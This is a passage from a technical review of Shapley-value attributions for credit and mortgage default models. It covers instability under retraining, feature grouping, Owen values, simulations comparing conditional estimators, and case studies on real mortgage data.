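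The critics have since softened their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traced the flaws solely to the contribution function and kept Shapley's formula. Its replacement function gives a feature credit when adding it to a set of known features is enough to guarantee the decision. In the arrears example, the arrears get all the credit and the ratio gets none. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value for the same purpose.

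It is unclear how much this affects default models in practice. The proofs show that bad cases exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves how often they occur to later research. Relevance is also a more useful concept for decisions than for probabilities. Nearly any change to a feature that the model uses will move a 12% prediction slightly, so few of those features would be irrelevant to the exact figure, but many could be irrelevant to whether it exceeds a 10% cut-off. The criticism therefore matters more when a lender uses Shapley values to explain a refusal than when an analyst uses them to explain a score.

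### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause another problem that appears only when a lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair). The reason is that if two equally good models rank income and the debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the pair is wrong for one of them. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

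Boosted trees make the effect worse. When two features are equally informative, the one that the first tree happens to use gains a lasting advantage. In an idealized version of boosting, its importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the other, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. Changing the random seed can reverse which feature has the advantage. By their account, a lender that retrained its model 20 times could find that income ranked first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio ranked first in the rest.

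Switching to conditional values does not help when the two features have equal causal effects, presumably because they are then almost tied and small differences between the models determine the order. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. This is sound advice for a developer who wants to know what matters for default in general, but it is less suitable for a refused applicant, because at most one of those models produced the applicant's score.

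## Attributing risk to groups of features

If income and the debt-to-income ratio swap ranks each time a lender retrains its model, the lender can report one attribution for both instead of ranking them separately. Related inputs that share an attribution are called a feature group.

Default models have many related inputs because modelers calculate them from the same few records. Aas and colleagues used Norwegian mortgage data in which 28 features came from six series of daily account records, such as the savings balance. These features were averages, maximums, minimums and measures of variability. Shapley values divide the effect on a prediction among such related features. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if several features are nearly exact measurements of the same underlying quantity, their conditional Shapley values are nearly equal. Suppose ten such savings features together lower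 a borrower's predicted risk by 5 percentage points. Each receives about half a point, so all ten rank below a single feature worth one point, and savings might not appear in a short list of the main factors.

Similarly, in a model of credit card default that Miroshnikov and colleagues built from 20 features, the credit limit ranked above each of six monthly bill amounts but below the six as a group.

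### Grouping by meaning or by dependence

The simplest way to group features is by meaning. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) divide the inputs of a car insurance model into personal information, track record and details of the car. A mortgage lender might group its inputs into income, property and payment history. Grouping by meaning also suits a category such as property type, which many programs store as several yes-or-no columns, because those columns describe one fact and need only one attribution.

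The alternative is to group features that are strongly correlated, whatever they mean. Aas and colleagues first measure the correlation between every two features $j$ and $k$ with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau_{jk}=\frac{C_{jk}-D_{jk}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C_{jk}$ is the number of pairs of borrowers that the two features rank in the same order, $D_{jk}$ is the number that they rank in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of borrowers. The denominator is the total number of pairs, so $\tau$ lies between −1 and 1. Because only the order matters, a few very large savings balances do not distort the result.

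The dissimilarity of features $j$ and $k$ is $1-|\tau_{jk}|$. It is 0 if they always rank borrowers in the same order, or always in opposite orders, and 1 if they have no rank correlation.

Every feature starts as its own group, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Aas and colleagues use complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest dissimilarity between a feature in one and a feature in the other. Suppose the dissimilarity is 0.3 between loan size and property value, 0.5 between loan size and income, and 0.7 between property value and income. Loan size and property value merge first. Income is then 0.7 from that group, even though it is only 0.5 from loan size, so it stays separate if the analyst stops merging at 0.6.

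The analyst can choose the number of groups with the Kelley-Gardner-Sutcliffe penalty instead of picking a stopping point by hand. The penalty is the scaled average dissimilarity within groups plus a weight times the number of groups. Large groups raise the first term and numerous groups raise the second, and the best number of groups is the one with the lowest total. Aas and colleagues set the weight at 0.1 instead of the usual 1, which permits more groups, and obtained twelve groups from their 28 features. They used the same groups for all borrowers because explanations would be hard to compare if the groups differed from person to person.

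Rank correlation can miss a relationship that rises and then falls, as mortgage debt may do with age. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient, which is zero only if two features are independent. They simulated seven features in three independent sets, with some features linked by a parabola, a sine wave or a circle. Clustering with the coefficient recovered all three sets, while ordinary correlation joined only two of the seven features.

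Groups formed by dependence can be hard to name. In the credit card data, one such clustering split six months of repayment status into three pairs, although a borrower would see a single payment history. In a practical companion paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas prefer groups based on meaning because people can interpret the result directly. In the earlier paper, they say that there is no gold standard for grouping and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings.

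### The group Shapley value and the summed group value

The group Shapley value applies Shapley's formula with whole groups as the players:

$$\phi_g=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{g\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{g\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

$\mathcal G$ is the set of all $G$ groups, $T$ is a set of groups that excludes $g$, and $v(T)$ is the prediction when every feature in those groups is known. The summed group value is simply the total of the separate Shapley values:

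$$\phi_g^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j\in g}\phi_j$$

Aas and colleagues measured a group's contribution by summing the Shapley values of its features. Jullum and colleagues later saw no reason to prefer this sum to a group Shapley value, which treats each group as a single feature, since the sum generally lacks the group value's properties and takes longer to compute. With 50 features, the sum requires evaluating about 10¹⁵ sets, whereas five groups have only 32. Computing group Shapley values is therefore more than 10¹³ times faster if each set takes about as long to evaluate. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python that computes them.

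Jullum and colleagues prove that the two values are equal under two conditions. The first is that the model has no interactions between groups, so that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each group:

$$f(x)=\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}f_g(x_g)$$

The second is that the groups are independent of each other, although features within a group may be correlated. A group's value is then $f_g(x_g)-\mathbb{E}[f_g(X_g)]$ by either method, its own part of the model minus the average of that part. The order in which groups become known makes no difference, because a group's effect doesn't depend on the values of the other groups, and those values don't help predict its own.

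Jullum and colleagues say that real data rarely meet these conditions. The two values can still agree when the conditions fail, as they did in some of the paper's simulations. A points scorecard has no interactions in log-odds, but income and property value are correlated, so the second condition fails. The proof is for conditional values. For marginal values, the first condition is enough, because the calculation ignores correlations between known and unknown features.

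A small example shows how interactions make the values differ. Suppose a model adds 6 percentage points of risk for borrowers who have frequent overdrafts (A1), a large maximum overdraft (A2) and a high loan-to-value ratio (B), and nothing for those who have only one or two of these. We compare a borrower who has all three with one who has none. The 6 points appear only when all three features are known, so the last feature to become known receives all 6.

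Each of the three features comes last in a third of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 2 points. The two features in the overdraft group therefore total 4 points, compared with 2 for the loan-to-value ratio. When the groups are the players, there are only two orderings, and each group comes last in one of them, so each has a Shapley value of 3 points.

If an amount appears only when a particular set of features is known, summing the features' Shapley values divides it equally among those features, while the group Shapley value divides it equally among the groups that contain them. Any contribution function is a sum of such amounts, some of which can be negative, so the two ways of dividing them account for every difference between the summed value and the group value.

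### Splitting and recoding inputs

Splitting one input into several can therefore raise the sum of its group's Shapley values. If the lender had stored the overdraft record as one feature, the overdrafts would have received 3 of the 6 points. With two features they receive 4, and if the record were split into five features, all needed for the extra risk, they would receive 5. The predictions are the same each time. Splitting can also lower the sum. In the earlier example with a duplicated overdraft count, the two copies together received 4.33 points, while a single count received 5. The group Shapley value is 5 with or without the copy.

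This protection applies only within a group. If a lender put A1 and A2 into different groups, there would be three players again, and the overdrafts would receive 4 points in total. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the same weakness when Shapley values are used to measure how much groups of training data contribute to a model. It calls splitting a group to increase its total credit a "shell company attack".

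Recoding need not be deliberate. A lender can record late payments in two columns, one for those under three months late and one for those over, or it can use one column for all late payments and another for those over three months late. Both codings hold the same information, and a modeler can adapt the model to give identical predictions from either. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example in which an applicant has 40 payments more than three months late. In their model, either these payments or a third feature would be enough to raise the predicted probability of default from almost 0 to almost 1. Under the first coding, the Shapley values of the two late-payment features sum to about one-half. Under the second, the 40 payments appear in both columns, either of which would be enough to raise the prediction, so the sum rises to about two-thirds. The group Shapley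 value is one-half in both cases.

Worse arrears can even reduce the summed value. In another model by Chen, Chen and Ye, arrears raise the predicted probability and a good external credit score lowers it. When an applicant's late payments increase from two to four, the summed value of the arrears falls from about 1.33 to 1.16. The prediction is close to 1 in both cases, so the attributions must add up to the same total. But the credit score offsets less of the risk when the arrears are worse, so its negative attribution shrinks from a third to a sixth, and the summed value of the arrears falls by the same amount. The group Shapley value stays at about 1.

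Chen, Chen and Ye found a similar reversal in a public credit scoring dataset with ten features. They took an applicant with several late payments and moved one from the count of payments 30–59 days late to the count of those 60–89 days late. The summed Shapley value for arrears fell, although the applicant's record had become worse.

The small examples use logistic models and explain their predictions as probabilities. In log-odds, these models have no interactions between groups, so the Shapley values of a group's features add up to the group's own Shapley value and the anomalies disappear. Boosted trees usually have interactions between groups in log-odds too, so changing the scale would not be enough to remove their anomalies.

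Chen, Chen and Ye argue from these cases that groups should follow regulation and financial knowledge. They cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, whose handbook stresses that models should be conceptually sound. An explanation that attributes less risk to worse arrears would be hard to defend by that standard. They recommend grouping features that count the same kind of event in the same unit, such as late payments of different lengths, and grouping a ratio with the quantities used to calculate it. They also recommend grouping features if any of them getting worse should always increase the group's attribution.

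The advice about ratios is difficult to apply to mortgages. The loan-to-value ratio would put loan size and property value in the same group, and a loan-to-income ratio would then add income. Following the advice strictly could put most of the application into one group.

It is unclear how much recoding matters in practice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that sorting age into bands moved it by up to 20 places in the importance ranking. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that sorting age into bands barely changed the rankings for a fixed model on another income dataset. The models in both studies predict income rather than default, and each study recodes a single feature, so they give only indirect evidence about splitting a payment history into several counts.

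### Owen values

A lender may want a group value that does not depend on how it splits the inputs, and still need attributions for the separate features. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, provide both. They first divide the prediction among the groups and then divide each group's value among its features. For a feature $j$ in group $g$, the Owen value is

$$\psi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{g\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq g\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|g|-|S|-1)!}{|g|!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup S\cup\{j\})-v(T\cup S)\bigr]$$

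$T$ contains the other groups that are already known in full, and $S$ contains the features already known in $j$'s own group. This is the same as averaging over only the orderings in which the members of each group are consecutive.

In the 6-point example, that rules out the two orderings in which the loan-to-value ratio comes between the two overdraft features. The ratio comes last in two of the four remaining orderings, and each overdraft feature comes last in one, so the Owen values are 3 for the ratio and 1.5 for each overdraft feature. The overdraft features' Owen values sum to 3, which is their group's Shapley value, whereas their ordinary Shapley values sum to 4.

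Owen values take more computation than group values but far less than ordinary Shapley values. For 50 features in five groups of ten, the complexity result of Miroshnikov and colleagues implies about 2¹⁵ (roughly 33,000) steps per feature. For their credit card data, they used the two-step Shapley value, which takes less computation than the Owen value. It uses the ordinary Shapley formula to distribute the value the group would have alone among its features, and splits the rest of the group's value equally among them.

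*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such methods, recommends Owen values when several signals come from the same source of evidence. Chen, Chen and Ye recommend them for credit scoring. In their example, the Owen total for arrears did not fall when the payment became later.

### Stability of group explanations

Grouping can also remove the difference between marginal and conditional values. In the earlier example of a borrower with a high income and a large loan, income had a value of −0.5 under the marginal method and 0.175 under the conditional method. If income and loan size form one group, both methods give the group a value of 0.5.

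Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional group Shapley values are identical, even when the model has interactions between groups. The analyst replaces all of a group's features together with values from the same person, so a debt-to-income ratio stays consistent with the income used to calculate it. Two models with nearly the same predictions for real borrowers therefore have nearly the same group Shapley values, which is not true of marginal values for single features.

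A simulation with two nearly duplicate features illustrated the difference. Two boosted-tree programs produced models whose predictions typically differed by 0.09. One model ignored the first duplicate and the other relied on it heavily, so each duplicate's marginal value typically differed by about 0.18 between the models. When the duplicates were grouped, the group's value differed by only 0.05.

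The improvement was smaller in the credit card data, where the correlations were weaker. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two boosted models with AUCs of about 0.80 on new data and compared their explanations with the features divided into 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. Group explanations differed less between the models than single-feature explanations did, but the total difference fell to about the size of the difference in predictions only with six groups. A lender may therefore have to accept very broad groups to get explanations as stable as the predictions.

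### What a group value hides

The value of 0.5 for loan size and income doesn't show that, under the marginal method, loan size raised the borrower's predicted risk and income lowered it. Features worth +5 and −5 points would give their group a value of zero, the same as a group that the model ignores.

Jullum and colleagues accept that group values generally don't support conclusions about single features. They consider the simpler explanation a strength in most situations, and suggest keeping any feature of particular interest separate. That works if the lender knows in advance which features will matter. In their car insurance example, the personal information group contains 13 features, including income, job category, marital status and gender. The group lowered the predicted probability of a claim for a 60-year-old married doctor, but its value does not show how much of the reduction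 came from gender, which an auditor checking for discrimination would need to know.

An underwriter cannot tell which late payment to check when an explanation attributes a refusal only to "payment history". Owen values would restore some of that detail by dividing the group's attribution among its features. But because those features are correlated, marginal and conditional Owen values can differ, and retraining the model can change which feature ranks first.

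## Simulations where the correct attribution is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the distribution of the features, so they can calculate the correct conditional Shapley values and measure each estimate's error. They cannot do this with real borrowers, because the true distribution is unknown.

Aas and colleagues ran such experiments with three features and with ten. The three features followed a Gaussian distribution, a skewed distribution with a long tail of extreme values, or a distribution with two peaks. In the Gaussian case, every pair of features had the same correlation, which ranged from 0 to 0.98. The outcome was either the sum of the features or the sum of three step functions, one for each feature, with a little random noise added in both cases. They fitted a linear regression to the sum of the features and an XGBoost model to the sum of the step functions.

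Each experiment had ten rounds. In every round they trained the model on 2,000 new records and explained its predictions for 100 others, which made 1,000 explained predictions in all. With three features they calculated the correct values by numerical integration. With ten features the integrals have up to nine dimensions, so they used Monte Carlo integration, which averages the model's output over random draws from the known distribution. They scored each method by its mean absolute error:

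$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_{j,\text{true}}^{(i)}-\hat\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of explained predictions, and $\hat\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the estimated attribution to feature $j$ in prediction $i$. In the earlier example of income and loan size, each marginal value differs from the corresponding conditional value by 0.675, so the mean absolute error is 0.675.

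### Four ways to estimate conditional values

Aas and colleagues kept most of Kernel SHAP but replaced its random draws from the training data with four other ways to fill in the unknown features.

The Gaussian method treats all the features as jointly Gaussian, so it needs only their means $\mu$ and their covariances $\Sigma$. If the features in $S$ have the values $x_S$, the unknown features have the mean

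$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

With two standardized features, this mean is $\rho x$, as in the earlier examples. The analyst draws many sets of values around it, runs the model on each and averages the outputs.

Account balances are rarely bell-shaped. The Gaussian copula method converts each feature to a Gaussian scale by rank, so the median savings balance becomes 0. It draws the unknown features on that scale and converts them back. The simulated balances then have the same skewed distribution as the real ones, but the method still assumes the features are related to each other as Gaussian features would be.

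The empirical method assumes no particular distribution. It combines the borrower's known values with the unknown values of each training record, and gives more weight to records that resemble the borrower:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance between the borrower and the record on the known features, adjusted for their variances and correlations. The estimate is noisy when $\sigma$ is small because it relies on a few close matches. A larger $\sigma$ brings in people who are less like the borrower, and as $\sigma$ approaches infinity the method becomes Kernel SHAP.

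Close matches become scarce when many features are known, because few people resemble a borrower in eight respects at once. The combined method therefore uses the empirical method for sets of up to three known features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger sets. Aas and colleagues devised this combination after seeing how the separate methods performed in their experiments, and they chose the limit of three ad hoc. The combined method's results in the same experiments therefore slightly overstate how well it works.

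### Results with three features

Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent. With Gaussian features and a linear model, all the other methods were more accurate once the correlation passed 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate in this setting, as expected, since its assumption was true. When the distribution had two peaks, the empirical method was more accurate than the Gaussian and copula methods, especially if the peaks were far apart. Results for the step functions were similar. Aas and colleagues also tested TreeSHAP on those models. It was slightly more accurate than Kernel SHAP for Gaussian and skewed features and less accurate for features with two peaks.

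The figure of 0.05 makes Kernel SHAP sound more fragile than it is, because its error at that correlation is still small. In the linear experiment every feature has a weight of 1 and a mean of 0, so the marginal value of the first feature is simply $x_1$. Working through Shapley's formula with the conditional contribution function gives the gap between the two kinds of value:

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}-\phi_1^{\text{marg}}=\frac{\rho(3+2\rho)}{3(1+\rho)}\left(x_1-\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\right)$$

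For features with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of this gap is about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.05 and about 0.31 at a correlation of 0.5. It falls to 0.11 at a correlation of 0.98, because the three features are then nearly equal and so are their attributions.

A program that calculated marginal values perfectly would have exactly these errors, so Kernel SHAP's poor score comes almost entirely from the choice to define the conditional values as correct. If Aas and colleagues had chosen the marginal values instead, Kernel SHAP would have scored best, and a perfect conditional method would have had an average error of 0.31 at a correlation of 0.5. Their simulations measure how well each method estimates conditional values, and can't settle whether a lender should want those values. They also can't show that better estimates help anyone. When Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues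 (2026) gave analysts eight kinds of Shapley explanation in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, none made the analysts' decisions more accurate.

### Ten features that imitate mortgage data

For the last experiment, Aas and colleagues chose skewed, heavy-tailed features to resemble those in their Norwegian mortgage data. Nine of the ten features affected the outcome through step functions. They fitted the model with XGBoost.

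| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best combined method had about a sixth of Kernel SHAP's error. The plain Gaussian method beat the copula method, even though the copula method is meant for skewed features.

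TreeSHAP's 1.181 is almost the same as Kernel SHAP's 1.182. The result is more damaging for TreeSHAP because it was supposed to account for at least some correlations, whereas Kernel SHAP ignores them by design. Frye and colleagues later found that TreeSHAP's results were close to marginal values, which is consistent with this.

The experiment only partly resembles mortgage data. The parameters that Aas and colleagues published imply that every pair of features has a correlation between about 0.23 and 0.79. In the real data, most pairs are nearly uncorrelated and a few groups of features are closely related. The simulated outcome is also continuous, unlike default, and includes no interactions between features. The six-to-one ratio may therefore be quite different for a real default model.

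An average error also doesn't show how often a method gives a feature the wrong sign or ranks the wrong feature first. A lender that has to list the main reasons for a refusal would want to know both.

### Simulations with feature groups

Jullum and colleagues used simulations to measure how much group Shapley values and summed group values differ when the conditions that make them equal don't hold. They treated neither as the truth, so their results measure disagreement rather than error. They generated ten Gaussian features and split them into either three groups (of four, four and two) or five pairs. They calculated both values from the true distribution, so errors in estimating the distribution could not affect the comparison.

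The first experiment used linear models, some with products of two features. The disagreement grew as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, but including products of features from different groups did not increase it. The second experiment used sums of cosines, some with more complicated interactions between pairs of features. When features from different groups interacted, the disagreement was large even for independent features, and correlation did not increase it further. Otherwise, it grew with correlation, as in the first experiment.

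This last result is puzzling because each of those interactions is between two features from different groups, and both methods split the effect of such a pair equally. With independent features, the two values should be identical. Jullum and colleagues estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, which introduces some error, but it is unclear whether that explains a large disagreement. The 6-point effect in the earlier example, which the two methods divided differently, depended on three features together. None of the simulated models included three-feature interactions, though boosted trees easily produce them.

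The third experiment held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. Weak correlation between groups produced little disagreement. With three groups, any increase in the correlation between groups widened the disagreement, but with five pairs, only a strong correlation did. These results support making groups as independent of each other as possible, whichever of the two values a lender reports.

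### Later comparisons of estimators

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, tested many more estimators. They simulated eight features, trained models on 1,000 records and explained 250 predictions. Unlike Aas and colleagues, they included models with interactions.

Several newer estimators use regression. The conditional contribution function is the prediction of the model's output from the borrower's known values alone that has the lowest expected squared error. An analyst can therefore train a second model to predict the default model's output from, say, income and loan size, and use its prediction as $v(S)$. Other estimators generate plausible values for the unknown features, using either decision trees or a neural network called a variational autoencoder.

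The main finding from 2019 held up. Filling in unknown features as if they were independent was accurate when the features were independent, but often the worst method when they were highly correlated. It did relatively better with only 100 training records, which were too few for the other methods to learn much about the correlations.

The Gaussian method was among the best in most of the simulations with Gaussian data, including those with interactions, but it did worse when Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and has nonlinear dependence. In those experiments, a method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and the variational autoencoder was generally second. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* found the same reversal in 2026. A lender doesn't know the distribution of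 its borrowers' features, so it can't count on the accuracy that the Gaussian and Burr methods reach when their assumptions are true.

There is less new evidence about the other two findings from 2019. The main comparisons by Olsen and colleagues leave out both TreeSHAP and the combined method. The combined method is still available in the *shapr* software, which lets users choose a different estimator for each size of feature set. The developers of *shapr* say the original version of TreeSHAP is often severely biased, but they base this partly on the 2019 experiments. Many of these studies also share authors, several of them at the Norwegian Computing Center, so the studies are not fully independent.

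### Ranking estimators on real data

Olsen and colleagues also compared the estimators on real datasets, where the correct values are unknown. They used a criterion from Frye and colleagues:

$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_SN}\sum_{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

$N_S$ is the number of feature sets, excluding the empty and full sets, and $N$ is the number of predictions. Because the true conditional average is the best prediction of the output from the known features, an estimator with a lower score is closer to that average, on average across feature sets and predictions. The lowest achievable score is unknown, so the criterion can rank estimators but can't show how good the best one is. It also measures errors in $v(S)$, which may cancel out in the Shapley values. In the simulations, Olsen and colleagues could calculate both the criterion and the mean absolute error,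 and the two gave similar rankings of the methods. Like the simulations, the criterion uses the conditional value as the target, so even perfectly calculated marginal values would score badly on correlated data.

The benefit of modeling correlations varied widely. In data on abalone, a shellfish, every pair of continuous features has a correlation above 0.775. Ignoring the correlations gave a score of 8.67, compared with 1.17 for the best methods. For a random forest that predicted wine quality, ignoring them gave 0.145, compared with 0.071 for the best. The empirical method scored 0.088 on the wine data and the Gaussian method 0.118, in line with the 2019 finding that the empirical method is better when the data are far from Gaussian.

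The dataset closest to consumer lending came from the US census. It had 14 features, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eight of the features were categories, such as occupation, so Olsen and colleagues could not apply the Gaussian, copula and empirical methods directly. A mortgage lender would have the same difficulty with property type. The method that ignored correlations scored 0.041, where lower is better. The best method, which trained a separate boosted-tree model for each of the 16,382 feature sets, scored 0.026 but needed 35 days of processor time. Three of the eight conditional methods, a linear regression and two neural networks, scored worse than 0.041. A poor estimate of a conditional value can therefore be further from the target than an estimate that ignores correlations.

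Recent work has reduced the computing time. The *shapr* paper reports that Olsen and Jullum (2025) matched the accuracy of Kernel SHAP's usual sampling with 5% to 50% as many feature sets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which can estimate $v(S)$ for a new set of features without retraining. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most tests. When the explained model's predictions change in steps, as those of boosted trees do, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but took a fraction of the time.

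The 2023 study's tests on real data use at most 14 features. The Norwegian mortgage model has 28, which gives about 268 million feature sets, so an analyst would have to sample the sets as well as estimate $v(S)$ for each sampled set.

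## Case studies on real mortgage data

Studies of real mortgage portfolios can show whether two methods give different explanations of the same borrower's prediction, but not which explanation is correct. Aas and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the Norwegian data that their last simulation had imitated.

### A Norwegian model built from account balances

In *Predicting Mortgage Default using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kvamme, Sellereite and colleagues (2018) studied 20,989 customers of DNB, Norway's largest financial services group, who had a mortgage or had been approved for one. They used six daily series for each customer: the balances of the checking account, savings account and credit card, the total of those three balances, the number of transactions on the checking account, and the amount paid into it. They left out everything else, including the property's value,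 the size of the loan and the interest rate, to see how much the account records could predict by themselves.

Kvamme and colleagues trained neural networks on the daily figures. Aas and colleagues instead used 28 summary features, such as averages and maximums, calculated from a year of each series.

The training set contained 12,696 customers, with account records from 2013 and defaults from 2014. The test set contained 1,921 other customers, whose records and defaults came from a little over a year later. Defaults were scarce because Norwegian house prices had mostly risen since 2003. Kvamme and colleagues therefore dropped many of the customers who had kept paying, so that defaulters made up 10% of the training set. They also counted training customers who were 60 days late as defaulters, as well as those 90 days late. DNB did not want to disclose its true default rate, so the researchers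 gave the test set an artificial rate of 5%, or 96 defaults.

These artificial rates do not distort the AUC, but they affect the explanations. The predicted probabilities are too high for the bank's real portfolio, and so is the average from which each explanation starts. The attributions in percentage points would therefore be different if the bank adjusted the model to its true default rate.

Aas and colleagues fitted an XGBoost model with 50 trees and default settings, which had an AUC of 0.88 on the test set. The earlier study used the same 90 features for a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees), which had an AUC of 0.91, and a logistic regression, which had 0.86. With only 96 defaults, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is unclear whether the XGBoost model was really better than the logistic regression.

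### A feature group with opposite signs

Aas and colleagues explained the XGBoost predictions with Kernel SHAP, which returns marginal Shapley values, and with the combined empirical and Gaussian method, which estimates conditional ones.

Of the four features plotted, the methods largely agreed on the attributions for two, the relative variability (the standard deviation divided by the average) of the savings balance and of the money paid into the checking account. They gave very different attributions to the highest checking balance and to the variability of the daily number of transactions.

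Correlation between features explains at least part of this pattern. The two features the methods agreed on are almost independent of all the others, whereas the highest checking balance is strongly related to many other features.

Aas and colleagues then added up the attributions in each of their twelve feature groups. One group held the average, maximum and standard deviation of the daily number of transactions, and another held only the relative variability of the checking balance. They showed the results for two customers. For both, the methods ranked the groups very differently and gave most groups widely different values.

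For one of these customers, the twelfth group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group under the combined method, but lowered it more than any other group under Kernel SHAP. Both explanations added up to the same prediction, so the combined contribution of the other eleven groups differed by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Grouping can remove such conflicts, as it did in the earlier example of income and loan size. If the twelve groups had been independent and the model had no interactions between them, both methods would have given each group the same total, apart from estimation error. Unless that error was very large, at least one of these conditions must have failed. Independence was doubtful because one of the six series is the sum of three others. Kernel SHAP can combine one customer's checking balance with another customer's total, producing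 a record whose accounts do not add up. Boosted trees are also likely to include interactions between groups.

Aas and colleagues warn that "an incorrect explanation may cause wrong conclusions and actions". The warning is reasonable, but their mortgage case doesn't show which explanation was incorrect, because the true values are unknown. They trust the combined method because of their simulations, which took the conditional values as correct. Two customers are also too few to show how often a group's sign reverses.

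The group figures are sums of individual features' Shapley values, not Shapley values computed for whole groups, and this could have contributed to the reversal. Group Shapley values would have removed the reversal if it came from interactions between independent groups, because the marginal and conditional versions are identical when the groups are independent. They might not have removed it if the groups were correlated and that correlation was the cause.

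### The Bank of England study

The Norwegian data do not include the loan-to-value ratio or the current interest rate. Both were among the main drivers in the UK model of Bracke and colleagues, who noted that these drivers are consistent with research in economics and finance.

To compute Quantitative Input Influence, the analyst replaces some of a loan's inputs with other values and records how much the prediction changes. The replacement values do not depend on the inputs left unchanged, so the results are marginal Shapley values. A conditional method could divide the prediction differently among correlated inputs.

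Bracke and colleagues used clustering to find groups of loans whose explanations differed. They attributed the differences to the model's nonlinearity. For example, an extra percentage point on the interest rate might add a lot to the predicted risk for a borrower with a high loan-to-value ratio but almost nothing for one who has nearly repaid the loan.

Clustering the explanations lets a model validator examine a typical explanation from each cluster instead of millions of separate ones. It also shows that a portfolio's main drivers may reveal little about a particular loan. But clustering does not test whether the explanations are right. If conditional Shapley values differ from marginal ones for many borrowers, the same loans could fall into different clusters depending on which values are used.

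Bracke and colleagues also ran simulations on data they had not used to train or test the model. They concluded that notable uncertainties about the model remained.

### Coefficients with unexpected signs

Conflicts similar to the sign reversals in the earlier invented models also occur in models of real mortgages. *The Economic Explainability of Machine Learning and Standard Econometric Models* (Kim and Shin, 2021) compares a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on 15,904 Freddie Mac loans made between 2005 and 2010, 6.9% of which defaulted between 2011 and 2013. In the logistic regression, a higher current loan-to-value ratio raised the risk of default, but a higher original ratio lowered it. Kim and Shin point out that earlier research had found the opposite for the original ratio, as had the logistic regression of Bracke and colleagues.

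The negative sign may be less strange than it looks, because the regression compares borrowers with the same current ratio. Suppose two borrowers both owe 90% of what their homes are worth today. One started at 95% and has gained equity through repayments or rising prices, while the other started at 80% and has lost equity. The borrower with the higher original ratio could well be safer.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values could also have opposite signs for this regression. If a borrower's original ratio was above average, its marginal value in log-odds would be negative. Its conditional value could be positive, because a high original ratio tends to come with a high current one, just as a high income came with a large loan in the earlier example.

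Scott (2026) had a similar problem with interest rates in *Mortgage arrears risk among UK first-time buyers*, a Financial Conduct Authority research note covering 3.1 million households. Of these, 75,271 fell into arrears, defined as a shortfall of at least two regular payments. Scott used a survival model to estimate the chance that a household with no arrears so far would enter arrears in the next six months. In some versions of the model, a larger rise in the interest rate appeared to reduce this risk. Scott thinks this is likely because, among borrowers who now pay the same rate, those with larger rises often started from lower rates.

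Scott also left the loan-to-income and debt-service ratios out of the survival model. They overlap with income and the loan-to-value ratio, and including all four made the coefficients unstable. For comparison, Scott fitted a boosted-tree model that could use all the measures of leverage. Its AUC was about 0.75, while the survival model's was about 0.67.

Boosted trees can predict well from overlapping features, but dividing the credit among those features remains difficult. Scott did not calculate Shapley values, but if a lender did for such a model, the separate attributions to the four measures could well be as unstable as the coefficients.

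### Other portfolios

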